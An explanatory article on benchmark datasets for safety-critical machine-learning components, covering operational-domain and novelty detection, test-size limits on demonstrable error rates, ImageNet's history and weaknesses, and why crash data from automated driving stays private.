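# Public benchmark datasets for safety-critical machine-learning components

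## What a benchmark for a safety-critical component has to measure

In machine learning, a benchmark is a public dataset or simulator with a fixed task, a fixed test procedure and a score, so that different groups can compare their methods on equal terms. Developers usually fit a model to a training set of examples with the right answers attached, then run it on a test set of examples that were not used in training. The simplest score is the share of right answers on the test set. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the best-known benchmark.

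A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) considers automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. More of these systems now contain components trained on data instead of programmed by hand, such as the pedestrian detector in a car. A benchmark scores one such component on its own, but safety depends on the whole system in use. Most of the difficulty is in working out what the component's score implies about the system's safety.

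### Five components of an automated car

The National Academies name five kinds of learned component that need benchmarks. An automated car can contain all of them.

The object detector takes a camera image and outputs boxes labeled car, cyclist or pedestrian. It is trained by supervised learning, in which people annotate thousands of images by hand and the model learns to reproduce their annotations. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by reporting one who is not there.

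Developers train such a detector on a fixed list of classes, but objects outside that list can appear on the road. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) says the detector has to react appropriately to these objects too. This is the job of a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input is of a kind absent from the training data. The National Academies want one attached to every learned component in the system.

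An operational-domain detector determines whether a car is currently inside its operational domain, the conditions in which its designers intended it to work. (Automotive and aviation sources call this the "operational design domain", or ODD.) The National Academies give the example of a car meant only for motorways, in daytime and good weather. Its detector might use satellite navigation to find the car's position and a camera to measure the light and check for fog or rain. The car should not drive itself outside the domain.

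The fourth component is the controller, which steers and brakes. Engineers can build one by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns which action to take in each observed state. Such controllers can be very effective, but they can also become unstable and crash.

Finally, the user model estimates what the human user knows, believes or attends to. A car that drives itself on the motorway but may hand control back needs to estimate whether the driver is watching the road and whether the driver realises that the car is, or is not, steering. The National Academies describe the aim as finding where the user misunderstands the situation, so that the car can correct the misunderstanding before the user acts on it.

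### Novelty inside the domain, and leaving the domain without novelty

The novelty detector and the operational-domain detector check for different conditions, so a car can need an alarm from either one without needing an alarm from the other.

Suppose a car on a dry motorway at noon encounters a mattress in its lane. The car was designed for this location and weather, but none of its training images contained such an object. If the same car keeps driving past sunset, it leaves its domain, because the evidence for its safety covers only daytime driving. This is true even if its object detector was also trained on night images and recognises everything it sees. The car would also leave its domain by taking an exit ramp into an ordinary town.

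Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the distinction as nested regions, using traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the domain but outside what the model has learned to cover. They also describe a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn, because the developers chose settings that gave the best overall score. Neither alarm is guaranteed to catch this case.

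The literature uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) defines the domain by the training data and treats the two terms as interchangeable. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates them because people describe an operational domain in terms of weather, road features and traffic, while a model receives pixels or laser points. It also explains that the two are easy to confuse because a change in the operational domain normally shifts the model's inputs. Nightfall, for example, also changes the pixels. Each test item in a benchmark therefore needs two labels, one for whether it falls inside the stated domain and one for whether the training data contained items of its kind. A dataset with a single "unusual" label cannot properly score either an out-of-domain detector or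 an out-of-distribution detector.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

The best image classifier the National Academies cite, from a 2019 paper, labels 97.0 percent of ImageNet test images correctly. They compare this with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), and conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

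The conclusion is sound, but the two numbers have different units. The first is an error rate per image for one component, whereas aviation targets are failure rates per hour of operation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, uses average probability per flight hour for equipment as installed on the airplane. The target also depends on how much harm the failure causes. In its description of European rules for a class of vertical take-off aircraft, the International Federation of Airworthiness gives the one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures and one in a thousand flight hours for minor ones.

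Converting a reliability requirement over time into a permitted failure rate per input is partly simple arithmetic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p. The chance of at least one failure in time t is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Ktp). At ten inputs per second, requiring a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight permits a failure rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At the same input rate, a classifier that errs on 3 percent of its inputs makes 1,080 errors an hour.

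The formula's rate of 1,080 failures an hour is far higher than any car's crash rate, even with a poor detector, because the formula counts every wrong output as a failure of the system. Most wrong outputs are harmless because the missed vehicle is far away or the detector finds it again a tenth of a second later. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier safety argument that makes one claim about crashes per million miles and another about a detector that correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images, but doesn't connect the two. They propose connecting them through sequences of errors. For example, a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic can tolerate one bad frame, but it may crash if a run of bad frames lasts long enough for the planning software to treat the road as clear. Engineers would therefore estimate how often the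 car waits to make such a turn, how often such a run occurs while it waits, and how often a crash follows.

Experimental evidence supports looking at runs of frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested how an automated car followed another vehicle as the quality of its perception varied. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until the car detected it in about 75 percent of them. The length of the gaps in detection, which a per-frame accuracy score doesn't measure, mattered much more.

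In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) predict the rate of severe collisions by multiplying the rate of serious perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. They estimated that probability at 19.9 percent from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Human drivers on those motorways have one severe accident in about 130,000 hours, so a car must have no more than one serious miss in about 20,000 hours to do roughly as well. They then ran an academic laser-based detector on 1.4 hours of public driving data and found three serious misses, lasting 17 frames in all. That is about 12 such frames an hour (the paper prints "errors/second", which must be a slip), which gives a predicted severe collision every 0.4 hours.

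The 0.4 hours is not a reliable estimate for a real car, because the calculation assumes that every vehicle ahead is standing still and that the car is driving at the speed limit, and the detector finds only about 90 percent of objects. The perception data also came from roads other than motorways, because no public motorway dataset was large enough. The result depends heavily on whether misses are counted as events or as frames. Three miss events in 1.4 hours make about two an hour, roughly a sixth of the rate counted by frames. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the same error rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for a hundred misses lasting five frames each, though the danger is quite different. Still, the calculation shows that a benchmark would have to supply continuous recordings, some measure of which errors matter, and figures for how often dangerous situations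 arise before anyone could turn its score into a failure rate.

### What a clean test can prove

Even with the units sorted out, there is a limit on what any test can establish, and it follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that a component fails on each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

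(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Reaching the same confidence that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Any failure raises the upper bound for a given number of tests. At 90 percent confidence, *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) puts the bound at 0.008 for 300 tests with no failures and 0.051 for 300 tests with ten.

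If the unit is an hour of driving, three billion hours would take one car about 340,000 years of nonstop driving, or a fleet of 10,000 cars 34 years. Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for aircraft software. With a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight and 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

Statistical testing works well at modest reliability targets, and engineers use it. The target for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain was one failure in 10,000 demands, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the number of tests needed for 99 percent confidence between 10,000 and 100,000. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) works through the example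 of a stop-sign recogniser with a permitted miss rate of 0.002. Fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 images of German stop signs would show with 99.99 percent confidence that the recogniser meets this target.

A test set of 100,000 images cannot support a claim of an error rate much below 3 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence, however good the recogniser. The size of any fixed test set limits how low an error rate it can demonstrate. A model that scores 100 percent has reached that limit, and a much safer model would get the same score.

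In practice the floor is higher than the number of images suggests, because the algebra assumes independent tests, and neighbouring frames of one video show the same street in the same light. The algebra also assumes that test cases occur in the same proportions as in operation. Where they do not, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting the results for each class of situation by how often that class is expected to arise in use. Weighting helps with situations that are too rare in the test set, but not with those missing from it. Another weakness of public test sets is that people tune their models to them. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a classifier's decision threshold after testing can make its reliability look better than it is.

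The one-in-a-billion figure therefore has to come from the design of the system. The National Academies suggest backing up the camera with radar and lidar (a laser scanner). If two sensors each miss one object in 10,000, and miss independently, both miss the same object once in 100 million. A test set of feasible size can check each sensor's miss rate, but the combined figure also depends on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment can justify this assumption for separately written versions of a program at such low failure rates. Sensors can also fail together, since fog can impair both a camera and a laser scanner. A benchmark can at least record the conditions of each test case, so that engineers can see whether the failures of two components tend to coincide.

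### Distribution shift and calibration

These bounds hold only for data like that in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it meets in use, and the National Academies list three causes. The training data may cover part of the operational domain thinly. They may come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Or situations that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts a medical-imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) divides shifts into semantic shifts, which require detecting novel inputs, and covariate shifts. In a covariate shift, as Hodge and colleagues define it, the inputs change while the relation between input and correct label stays the same. For example, a stop sign at night is still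 a stop sign, but a model trained on daytime images may miss it. If the training and test sets come from the same recordings, the test score does not show how any of these shifts would affect the component.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a car predicts with probability 0.99 that a pedestrian will end up in one of a set of places, the pedestrian should do so in 99 of 100 such cases. A well-calibrated component can make many errors and still be useful, because the car can slow down whenever the predicted probability is low. The National Academies note that simple methods of correcting a model's probabilities need very little data, but the data have to resemble the component's inputs after deployment, so distribution shift can undo the correction. They also want calibration measured within each scenario, meaning each class of operating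 situation, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing at night. Otherwise, a detector that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day can appear well calibrated on average. The 3/n bound also applies here. A few hundred cases give a fair check on a predicted probability of 0.99, but no test set of feasible size can check a predicted error probability of one in a billion.

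## ImageNet: how one dataset changed computer vision

A group around Fei-Fei Li at Princeton University started ImageNet in the late 2000s to collect pictures of nearly everything that has a name. The group took the names from WordNet, an English database that groups words with the same meaning into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with dog breeds under "dog" and "dog" under broader kinds of animal. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to fill most of WordNet's 80,000 sets with 500 to 1,000 clean photographs each. The group did not get that far, but by August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 sets, about 650 per set, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

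### Building the collection

The group found candidate pictures by typing each category's synonyms into several image search engines. A search engine returns at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the group ran more queries. For the whippet, a small racing dog, it also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

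Many of the search results did not show the right object, so the group hired workers to check them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the pictures that contained the object. Labelling ran from July 2008 to April 2010 and involved about 49,000 workers.

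Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more about whether a picture shows a Burmese cat than about whether it shows a cat. The group therefore varied the number of votes by category. At least ten workers voted on each picture in an initial sample from the category, and the group used these votes to estimate how reliable a given level of agreement was. For the remaining pictures, it collected votes until the confidence in each label passed a fixed threshold. Independent checkers later reviewed 80 categories and found that 99.7 percent of the pictures were labeled correctly.

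That is a good result for crowd work on this scale. But the procedure also removes any picture on which workers could not agree, and those are probably harder than average for a machine too. A later audit showed that this had a large effect on scores.

### The yearly challenge

From 2010 to 2017 the group ran a public contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, on 1,000 of the categories. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had used 20 categories and about 20,000 images. The 2012 ImageNet challenge had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning, and 100,000 test images. The organisers published the test images without their labels. Teams sent their predictions to a server and learned their scores when the contest closed.

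The main task was to name the object in each picture. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, so each picture has only one label. This creates a problem when a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, because a program that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers dealt with it by allowing five guesses. If dᵢⱼ is 0 when guess j for image i matches the label and 1 when it does not, then over N images

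top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ.

Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the program's five guesses matches the label. Top-1 error counts only the most confident guess, so it is always at least as high.

The table gives the winning top-5 errors. Those up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017).

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
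|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | hand-designed features (NEC) |
| 2011 | 25.8% | hand-designed features (Xerox) |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | convolutional networks (Clarifai) |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet |
| 2015 | 3.6% | ResNet |
| 2016 | 3.0% | convolutional networks |
| 2017 | 2.3% | SENet |

The 2012 winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, whose program is now known as AlexNet. Earlier winners had trained only a classifier, using features that engineers designed by hand, such as descriptions of the edges around chosen points in the picture. AlexNet learned both the features and the classifier from the pixels. It was a deep convolutional network with 60 million adjustable parameters. Such a network slides small learned filters across the picture and passes the results through further layers of filters.

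The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2 percent, almost ten percentage points worse than AlexNet. The next three teams were close behind, at 27.0, 27.1 and 29.6 percent. With 100,000 test images, the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up is too large to be due to chance. The organisers' 99.9 percent confidence intervals were 16.0 to 16.8 percent for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for the runner-up.

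*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts the error of a trained human at about 5 percent and notes that people sometimes call ResNet's result "super-human". The evidence for the human figure is slight, because Russakovsky and colleagues tested only two people. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error of 5.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on 100 images and had an error of 12.0 percent on 258 test images.

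GoogLeNet and the first person also made different kinds of mistakes. About 37 percent of the person's errors came from confusing similar kinds of animal (the challenge has 120 breeds of dog), and another 24 percent from not remembering that the right category was on the list. About 21 percent of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, and none of the person's did. A driver doesn't need to tell dog breeds apart, but does need to see small objects far down the road. Fewer total errors on this test are therefore weak evidence that a machine sees well enough to drive.

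### Did the dataset cause the progress?

The National Academies write that ImageNet spurred computer vision researchers to develop deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Elsewhere in the same report, the Academies jointly credit large datasets, network designs and computing power. The ImageNet contest results support the second account much better.

The 2012 contest was close to a controlled experiment because every team in the main ranking trained on the same images. The ten-point gap must therefore come from what the teams did with them. Without AlexNet, the best error in 2012 would have been 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the winning 25.8 percent of 2011. The organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which probably made the task harder, but two years of work on the data had still brought little improvement in the older methods. The organisers announced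 that the 2016 contest would use the same classification data as in 2012 (ImageNet, 2016), so the fall in error from 16.4 to 3.0 percent came from better methods and more computing.

Much of AlexNet came from outside ImageNet. Researchers had trained convolutional networks since the 1980s, and *Academic competitions* (2023) calls 2012 their renaissance. The Toronto team trained its network on graphics processors, which were built for video games and can do many simple calculations at once. It also used dropout, a new technique that randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that they would not depend too much on each other. Graphics processors alone do not explain AlexNet's success, since a University of Amsterdam team had already used one in 2011 to train an older type of classifier.

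ImageNet's most obvious contribution was scale. AlexNet had about 47 parameters for every ImageNet training image, and a network that large could have memorised a collection as small as PASCAL VOC. Russakovsky and colleagues say that ImageNet's large training set, together with efficient code and graphics processors, made it possible to learn directly from pixels.

The effect of a dataset's size is hard to measure, but some idea of it comes from the challenge's object-detection task, in which a program has to draw a box around every object from 200 categories. The winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the organisers also enlarged the training set. The 2013 winner's method, run unchanged on the larger set, scored 26.3, so the extra images added 3.7 points. The same team's new method scored 32.0 on the larger set. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that each addition of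 data raised scores by one to four points and that most of the rise came from better methods. These results show the effect of adding data to an already large collection, and are much weaker evidence about whether AlexNet could have succeeded with a small one.

The common score and the contest also made the result hard to dismiss. The teams had trained on the same data and could not see the test labels. If the Toronto team had reported a ten-point improvement on its own pictures, rivals could have said the pictures were easy. The next year, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

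Developers can also train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task for which they have fewer examples. In the 2014 detection contest, most teams that were allowed outside data added the classification images to their training data. Doing so raised the Amsterdam team's score from 32.0 to 35.4.

*Academic competitions* concludes that the challenge was a catalyst and test bed for these advances but did not provoke them. That seems about right. The dataset was probably necessary for the 2012 breakthrough but clearly not sufficient.

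Researchers in other fields soon wanted their own ImageNet. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) lists SpaceNet, ShapeNet, MusicNet, EventNet and a Medical ImageNet among its imitators. Yet the National Academies wrote in 2025 that public datasets existed for very few safety-critical applications. If the National Academies' account of ImageNet is too simple, a new dataset for one of these applications should not be expected to produce the methods by itself, though it could still show everyone which methods work.

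### Overfitting to a reused test set

A test set gives an unbiased score the first time someone uses it. If researchers try many models on it and keep the ones that score best, they also select for luck. Suppose that 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make their errors independently. On 50,000 images, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 percentage points, and the luckiest model will score roughly 0.6 points too high. Developers who repeatedly adjust a model in response to its test score can inflate the score even more. Statisticians call the result overfitting to the test set.

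The challenge's hidden labels only partly guarded against this, because most researchers developed and scored their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. After almost ten years of this practice, many people expected much of the reported progress to turn out to be false.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested the suspicion by making a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the original group had used, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. The new set had 10,000 images, ten per category. They then ran models from the previous decade on both sets.

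Every model did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into parts. Write S for the old test set and D for the whole population of pictures it represents, S′ and D′ for the new ones, and L for the error rate on each. Then

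L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of overfitting, the second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is sampling error. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point, far too small to explain the drop. The drop must therefore come from overfitting, harder images, or both, and a single model's result can't show how much each contributes.

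A comparison of many models can. If the newer models owed their gains to overfitting, those gains should shrink or vanish on pictures that nobody had tuned for. They grew slightly instead. The two top-1 accuracies, in percent, fit a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the progress was real. Recht and colleagues cannot rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but this would not have misled anyone about which model was better.

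Recht and colleagues' leading explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, they built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, varying how they chose pictures based on the share of workers who had selected each one as an example of its category. They removed wrong labels from all three sets by hand. On the set with the most popular pictures, which 93 percent of workers had selected on average, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set. On the set where the average was 85 percent, they scored 3.2 points lower. The main set, which the researchers had matched as closely as they could to the original, had an average of 73 percent, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it.

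Changing how clear a picture had to be for inclusion moved the average score by 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet, even though all the pictures were correctly labeled. An accuracy figure therefore depends on details of data cleaning as well as on the model. This matters little when comparing two models, since both are tested on the same pictures. But a safety case needs to know how often a component will fail, and the failure rates measured on the old and new test sets were very different.

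### Wrong labels and revealing backgrounds

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten popular test sets, including ImageNet's, are wrong. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. Removing or correcting the wrong labels did not change the relative rankings of models, a milder result than the title suggests.

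The challenge's organisers had found a much lower rate for ImageNet of 0.3 percent, or 5 wrong labels in a random sample of 1,500 test images. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one is an average over ten datasets and the checks differed. Even the lower rate matters for safety, because it implies about 300 wrong labels among the 100,000 test images, and a perfect classifier could appear to make up to that many mistakes. That is a hundred times the limit that the size of the test set alone imposes. Demonstrating a very low error rate requires labels that are more reliable than the component, which crowd workers voting on photographs cannot provide.

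A classifier can also label an image correctly for the wrong reason. The National Academies call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a correlation in the data that has no causal basis. For example, a model might learn to recognise a boat by the water around it and then miss a boat on a trailer. In 2011 the challenge's organisers added a task in which the program also had to draw a box around the object, partly to test whether it had learned the object's appearance or only its surroundings.

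The best entries in the ImageNet challenge correctly named 96.4 percent of very large things, such as mosques, boathouses and steel arch bridges, which was better than for small objects, but they located only 73.4 percent. For the next size down, which includes lions and killer whales, they located 82.4 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues infer that the largest things tend to have distinctive backgrounds, which help a program name them but not find them. The evidence is indirect because it compares different kinds of object rather than the same object against different backgrounds, and it does not show how much of the overall score depends on such clues. The classification score does not distinguish a program that recognizes an object from one that relies on its background, and a car using the second kind could fail to recognize a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

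### Where ImageNet stands now

The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes ImageNet's role as a benchmark as essentially over. Researchers still use it to test new network designs. For example, *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) reports its large-scale experiments on the 1,000-category version. There is a reasonable case for this practice, since Recht and colleagues cite earlier work which found that better ImageNet models usually also do better on other image datasets after retraining on them.

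The 97.0 percent that the National Academies present as the best accuracy so far comes from a paper on EfficientNet, a family of networks. They do not say whether it is top-1 or top-5 accuracy, but it is almost certainly top-5. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested, the state of the art in 2018, had 83 percent top-1 and 96 percent top-5 accuracy on the original images, and a 14-point rise in top-1 accuracy in a year is implausible. If the figure is top-5, it was not a record, because the 2017 contest winner had reached 97.7 percent by combining several networks.

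Models fall even further short of safety requirements when judged by top-1 error, which is the more relevant measure because a pedestrian detector cannot make five guesses. At ten images per second, the 17 percent top-1 error of the best 2018 model would mean more than 6,000 errors an hour, compared with the 1,080 calculated earlier from top-5 error.

ImageNet's long life also illustrates a complaint critics make about machine learning, that researchers tend to pick the datasets earlier papers used while other good ones go unnoticed. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) review such criticism in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* and ask what the websites that store and share datasets could do about it. Public rankings reward small gains on a single number, usually without a margin of error. On a well-known ranking for MS MARCO, a text-search dataset, a review found no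 significant difference between the top three models.

Poor documentation can do more harm than either. Longjohn and colleagues describe a popular medical dataset of blood tests, meant for predicting how much alcohol a person drinks. Its creators added one column only to divide the rows into training and test sets. The documentation did not make this clear, and many highly cited papers trained models to predict that column as if it were a diagnosis, which made their results meaningless. In a survey of more than 100 papers that introduced image datasets, 36.6 percent gave no description of the people who made the labels.

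Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories review datasets before release, require a named contact and give every revision a version number. They also suggest private test sets and "living" datasets, to which the creators keep adding new cases. They mention driving as a field that needs living datasets, because new types of vehicle keep appearing on the roads. The drawback is that scores from different years may no longer be comparable. This is probably acceptable for a safety-critical component, since a fixed test set becomes less and less like the road, and developers can rerun an old model on the new version.

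### What the design leaves out for safety

ImageNet's score weights all mistakes equally. In the first two years, the organisers also tried a "hierarchical" error, which penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more heavily than confusing two breeds of dog, according to how far up the WordNet hierarchy one has to go to find a category that contains both. They dropped it because it ranked the teams in the same order as the simpler measures. That was sensible for a contest, but the ranking does not measure how much harm the teams' errors would do. The hierarchical error does not measure harm either, because it is based on closeness of meaning. Two speed-limit signs are very close in meaning, but reading 30 as 80 could kill someone. The National Academies have proposed safety benchmarks that would instead attach a level of harm to each scenario.

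Averaging over 1,000 categories also hides failures in any one of them. If a classifier got every picture of one category wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved on each category. These best results averaged 94.6 percent, and 121 categories reached 100 percent, but the lowest was 59.0 percent. The hard categories included hooks, water bottles and other metallic or transparent things. An engineer who cared about one category would have just 100 test images of it, and even a perfect score on those would show only that the error rate is probably below 3 percent. A rare situation within a category, such as a cyclist seen from behind in heavy rain, might not appear in those 100 images.

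ImageNet has no operational domain. Its pictures are whatever people had put on the web, and the object fills 35.8 percent of the frame on average. Critics complained early on that the objects were too large and too central. Russakovsky and colleagues replied that 537 of the categories have objects as small on average as those in PASCAL VOC, which is a fair answer if the aim is to compare programs. But a car has to recognise a pedestrian while there is still time to brake, when the pedestrian may fill only a tiny part of the image. A car also receives a continuous stream of images, and ImageNet's single photographs cannot be used to measure how long a miss would last. Every test picture belongs to one of the 1,000 categories, so the benchmark does not test whether a program can report that it does not recognise something.

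ImageNet's labels do not record the weather, the light or the camera, so they cannot be used to measure how a classifier performs at night or in fog. Recht and colleagues mention experiments in which the accuracy of standard models dropped significantly after other researchers added a snow-like pattern to the validation images. ImageNet contains few pictures of falling snow, so a model with this weakness can still score very well.

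## Crash data from automated driving: why safety-critical data stay private

Some of the most useful recordings for testing an automated car's components come from its crashes and near-crashes, which researchers call safety-critical events. The companies that run the cars keep almost all of these recordings private, whereas ImageNet's makers could download pictures that millions of people had already put on the web. Public datasets contain few safety-critical events, partly because they are rare and expensive to label, and partly because of privacy law, fear of lawsuits and commercial secrecy.

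### How much driving a thousand crashes takes

*SynSHRP2* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US had 3.29 police-reported crashes per million miles driven in 2022. That is one crash every 304,000 miles on average, so collecting data on 1,000 crashes would take about 304 million miles of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, one car would need about 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of nonstop driving.

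Ordinary public datasets are far smaller than this. BDD100K, a popular collection of driving video, has a little over 1,000 hours. At 30 miles per hour, that covers about 30,000 miles, in which we should expect about 0.1 crashes.

The largest company fleets have driven far enough to record many crashes. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2026 Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving and Waymo over 100 million autonomous miles. At the average US rate, those distances would include about 30,000 police-reported crashes for Tesla and 330 for Waymo. The real numbers surely differ, partly because Tesla's customers are supposed to take over before a crash. Still, the rarity of crashes is a much weaker explanation for the lack of public crash data than for universities having none of their own.

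A thousand crashes would also include few examples of some scenarios. Shi and colleagues' dataset has 8,798 crashes and near-crashes, all from cars with human drivers, and only 67 involve cyclists. At that proportion, 1,000 crashes would include about eight with cyclists. A component would have to handle 300 cyclist cases without error to show a failure rate below 1 percent, and collecting 300 cyclist crashes would take about 12 billion miles.

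Near-crashes help, since the same dataset has 3.7 of them for every crash. But they are a biased substitute for crashes, because in each one somebody avoided the collision.

### Twelve interviews with insiders

For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in the industry about why companies do not release such recordings. Six worked in the traditional car industry and six in specialised automated driving. The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks because companies protect their intellectual property and open recruitment proved difficult. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

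The paper describes all twelve participants as company employees, but its table lists one as a university professor. Most were engineers or researchers and none was a lawyer, so their accounts are better evidence of how companies handle data than of why legal departments refuse to release it. The timing may also have mattered, since companies are probably more secretive when they are nervous. Around then, Waymo was laying off staff, Argo AI had closed and Cruise was cutting its fleet after incidents.

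### The cost of finding and labelling events

A test car records data continuously without marking the dangerous moments. One interviewee said there was no easy way to find the 20 scenarios in which a vehicle had struggled most. Another said that anyone who wants to study failed handovers from car to driver first has to define what counts as one, then label the recordings.

Labellers need some knowledge of driving safety to decide whether a swerve was dangerous, whereas ImageNet's makers could pay strangers to identify what a picture showed. One interviewee's company first hired outside labellers and later built its own labelling department of 600 to 700 people, all in the United States.

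Publicly funded projects have faced the same cost. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of thousands of American volunteers and recorded over a million hours of everyday driving. Shi and colleagues call it the largest study of its kind and put the cost of collecting, storing and managing the data at about $155 million. Deciding how to label the events required a separate research project. The $155 million comes to about $17,600 for each of the 8,798 events, although it also covered the data from uneventful driving.

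### Privacy and liability

Shi and colleagues treat privacy as a main obstacle. Researchers need ethics board approval and a user certification to get the original SHRP 2 recordings, and then have access for a limited time under strict rules. The people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed thought privacy was much less important. Most of the interviewees' companies already blur the faces of people in the street, and one was working on ways to compute with encrypted data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be just an excuse.

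The two accounts can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of data. A company's test car mostly films strangers, whose faces can be blurred without altering the traffic scene. SHRP 2 followed volunteers in their own cars and logged their GPS positions, so even with faces blurred, its data show where particular people drove and what they did just before a crash. Engineers' views are also weak support for the word "excuse", since engineers may consider a legal problem solved when their lawyers do not.

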